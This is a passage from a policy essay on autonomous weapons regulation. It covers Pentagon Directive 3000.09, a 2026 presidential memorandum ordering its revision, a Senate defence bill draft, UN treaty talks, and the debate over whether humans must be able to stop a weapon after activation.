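| Automatic defence of a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles | No | Operators supervise it, and it defends people against objects |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Yes | The exemption for defensive weapons covers only attacks on objects |
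| Loitering munition that searches an area for radars | Yes | It selects its own targets and isn't defending anything nearby |
| Drone that attacks only vehicles an operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone after an update meant to let it select vehicles itself | Yes | It now has an autonomous mode |

The exemption for defensive weapons relies on human supervision during missile salvos, when it is hardest. Waiting for approval during such an attack could be fatal, but a weapon meant to hit objects can still kill people, as the Patriot did when its computer misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile.

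The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, in the AGORA collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces a legislative provision that requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice of such waivers. Notice would let others see how often the department uses the exception, but wouldn't restrict the department's use of it.

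Written rules also need staff to apply them. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

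Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service, and a department short of people who understand such requirements will find it harder to provide one. The survey does not show that anyone broke the directive, because some projects were at an early stage, the sample included analysis software as well as weapons, and the guidelines come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO's review director distinguished from a binding instruction.

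### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

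It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This covers an operator who aborts a drone's dive. Because the definition sets no deadline for the correction, it could also cover a unit that reviews a day's attacks and corrects the software overnight, which is too late to protect people who were near the targets.

The memorandum is stricter about who may switch a system off. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The Pentagon has an obvious interest in this rule after its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. The rule protects a unit from losing its software during a battle, but it also means that a company that discovered a dangerous fault could not shut the system down itself and would have to persuade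 the military to act.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that begin with a recommendation from decision support software. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He had received no answer when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

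Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is reasonable for weapons that consistently miss, since commanders notice such failures, but it is less reassuring about rare mistakes, which a short test may not reveal. Senator Mike Rounds had the opposite worry, that any policy on AI would be out of date within six months, which the yearly review only partly addresses.

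By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public record of a revised directive. One may still exist, since the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV. Until a new text appears, outsiders can judge a weapon only against the 2023 version.

The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up a new command for uncrewed forces, which will use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon plans to choose the commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. None of the deadlines Vincent lists concerns the directive.

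### The Senate committee's draft

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which the Pentagon could not then change by itself. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds features that weapons must have:

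- supervision by human operators;
- methods for intervention or termination;
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

These requirements suit a drone with a good radio link but are harder to apply to a munition without one, which the directive allows after senior review. If "supervision" includes the decision to launch, the munition might comply. If an operator must be able to intervene in flight, the draft would in effect ban it, although the committee also wants to write the existing review into law. A vehicle's protection system, which must react faster than any person can, could comply only if "manual control" includes switching it off.

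Records of target selection could settle disputes that are now almost impossible to resolve, such as whether the Kargu-2 chose its own targets in Libya. An American law, however, would cover only American systems. The draft law also calls for a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because accidents alone are too rare to show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes.

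The draft gives the Pentagon's operational test office much of the responsibility for realistic testing. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and Congress would have to reverse much of the cut for the office to do the additional work.

The committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

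NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what human judgment would involve, while the Arms Control Association describes the new requirements as an attempt to define it. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill lists what the machine must provide, such as data and a way to stop it, but gives little guidance on what the operator must do with them. An operator could meet every listed requirement and still approve attacks without reviewing them.

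The committee's majority is open to these weapons, and in the draft it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The majority took most of the draft's language on autonomy from a bill by two senior Democrats. The draft has no legal force unless the House and Senate agree on one text and the president signs it, and provisions can change or disappear before then.

### What the treaty talks produced

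International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block or weaken a text.

UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia secured the removal of several safeguards from the experts' draft in September 2026. One would have required a person to verify AI-identified military targets before a strike. Others would have required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably" and users to take ethical considerations into account. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, in a fuller account of the same report, says that the changes took about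 15 hours on the last day. The US and Russian delegations each had around ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments.

The report relies on three people who knew about closed meetings, so outsiders cannot easily check who proposed what. UNN's headline is misleading because the two governments changed a proposal, not a rule in force. Both accounts describe what the delegations removed from the draft, but not what the remaining text requires on human control or on deactivating a weapon.

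The verification clause was the most demanding of those removed. Taken literally, it would have required human consent for every target that AI identified, which goes well beyond American policy. It would also have been hard to reconcile with defences that use AI and fire in seconds. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch expects weak rules to lead to more civilian deaths and less accountability. Her concern is most convincing for attacks in populated areas, where a person might notice something the software missed.

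The reported US opposition to the word "predictably" is harder to understand, because the Pentagon's own directive requires confidence that weapons will "function as anticipated". A government may accept a standard as its own policy, which it can waive, but refuse to make it an obligation to other countries.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). According to A News, member states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The result could be a binding protocol or something weaker. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a treaty was still possible.

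The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding text. It cited a resolution, approved by a UN General Assembly committee the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Despite this wide support, the Geneva talks still decide by consensus, so they are unlikely to impose any new duty on an unwilling military for at least two years.

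### Whether control must continue after activation

Many governments use the phrase *meaningful human control* for the standard they want. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, reports that 42 states endorsed it in a joint statement in September 2025. British military policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", although a related British document also refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

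These phrases leave open whether a person must be able to stop a weapon after activating it. A government could count a carefully planned launch as meaningful control, or it could require that operators be able to abort until the last moment. Devitt, the philosopher who proposed advance control directives, calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and notes that some people ask why "control" alone isn't enough.

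The ICRC takes a clear position on the question. As Devitt reports, in 2021 it called for effective human supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation. Its main reason is that people have difficulty anticipating and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons. The argument can be spelled out in four steps:

1. Whoever activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where.
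2. The surroundings may change between activation and attack.
3. The law protects the people who are actually there at the time of the attack, including those who arrived after the launch.
4. Someone must therefore be able to stop the weapon when the original judgment no longer holds.

This argument is meant to protect people like the families who camped in the wood after a commander had approved an attack there.

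The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, even if they have a stop control, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons.

Directive 3000.09 expresses the American position that people can exercise enough judgment before a weapon is activated. They do so by choosing and testing the weapon, training the crew and setting the conditions of its use. The strongest examples for this position are weapons in places where little can change, such as the deep-water mine CAPTOR, and weapons too fast for anyone to supervise, such as vehicle protection systems and the skeets in Work's example.

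Devitt, a philosopher who does not speak for the US government, reaches a similar conclusion. She accepts that training can speed up some ethical reactions, much as pilots practise quick responses, but argues that careful deliberation can't be sped up, so people have to do it beforehand if machines keep getting quicker. She also notes that militaries have used software for more than 40 years to keep weapons within the law.

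Her account of responsibility limits this argument, however. She holds that people are morally responsible only if they had the knowledge to decide and could reasonably foresee the consequences. A commander can foresee most of what might happen when sending a munition into open sea for ten minutes, but not when sending it to search a busy road for six hours. The longer a weapon searches and the more people move through the area, the less an earlier judgment can account for and the more useful a later intervention becomes.

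The two positions are therefore closer for some weapons than their wording suggests. The ICRC's demand for "timely" intervention can't apply literally to a system that reacts in milliseconds unless switching it off beforehand counts. The American argument also doesn't justify leaving an abort control out of a slow munition with a working radio. Cost, weight and the risk of jamming may be good reasons to leave it out, but they have nothing to do with whether the earlier judgment was sufficient.

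A rule that requires an override can also fail in practice, because an override that nobody can use still satisfies it. A manufacturer could add an abort button to a munition whose operator sees the target only in the last second. That button would arguably count as one of the Senate draft's "methods for intervention or termination." Hawley's complaint about "a warm body" at the controls of a Patriot describes the same problem from the operator's side.

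Some existing wording covers when people must be able to intervene. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let people end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the ICRC uses the word "timely". Neither specifies a time limit, and no single limit would suit both a naval gun and a drone that circles for an hour. A regulator could instead require each military to state the last moment at which an intervention works, and to test ordinary crews against that deadline with realistic distractions and misleading displays. If 29 crews in a row stopped a mistaken attack in time, the military could be 95 per cent confident that at least nine in ten crews would succeed under similar conditions.

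Commanders can comply on paper with rules about decisions before launch, just as operators can with a duty to intervene. They can sign a plan they have barely read, and an inspector has little basis for objecting under the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Opponents of a duty to intervene may argue that lawmakers should focus on these earlier decisions if overrides so often go unused, but it is much harder for a regulator to measure how carefully a commander considered an attack the day before than whether an operator stopped it in time.
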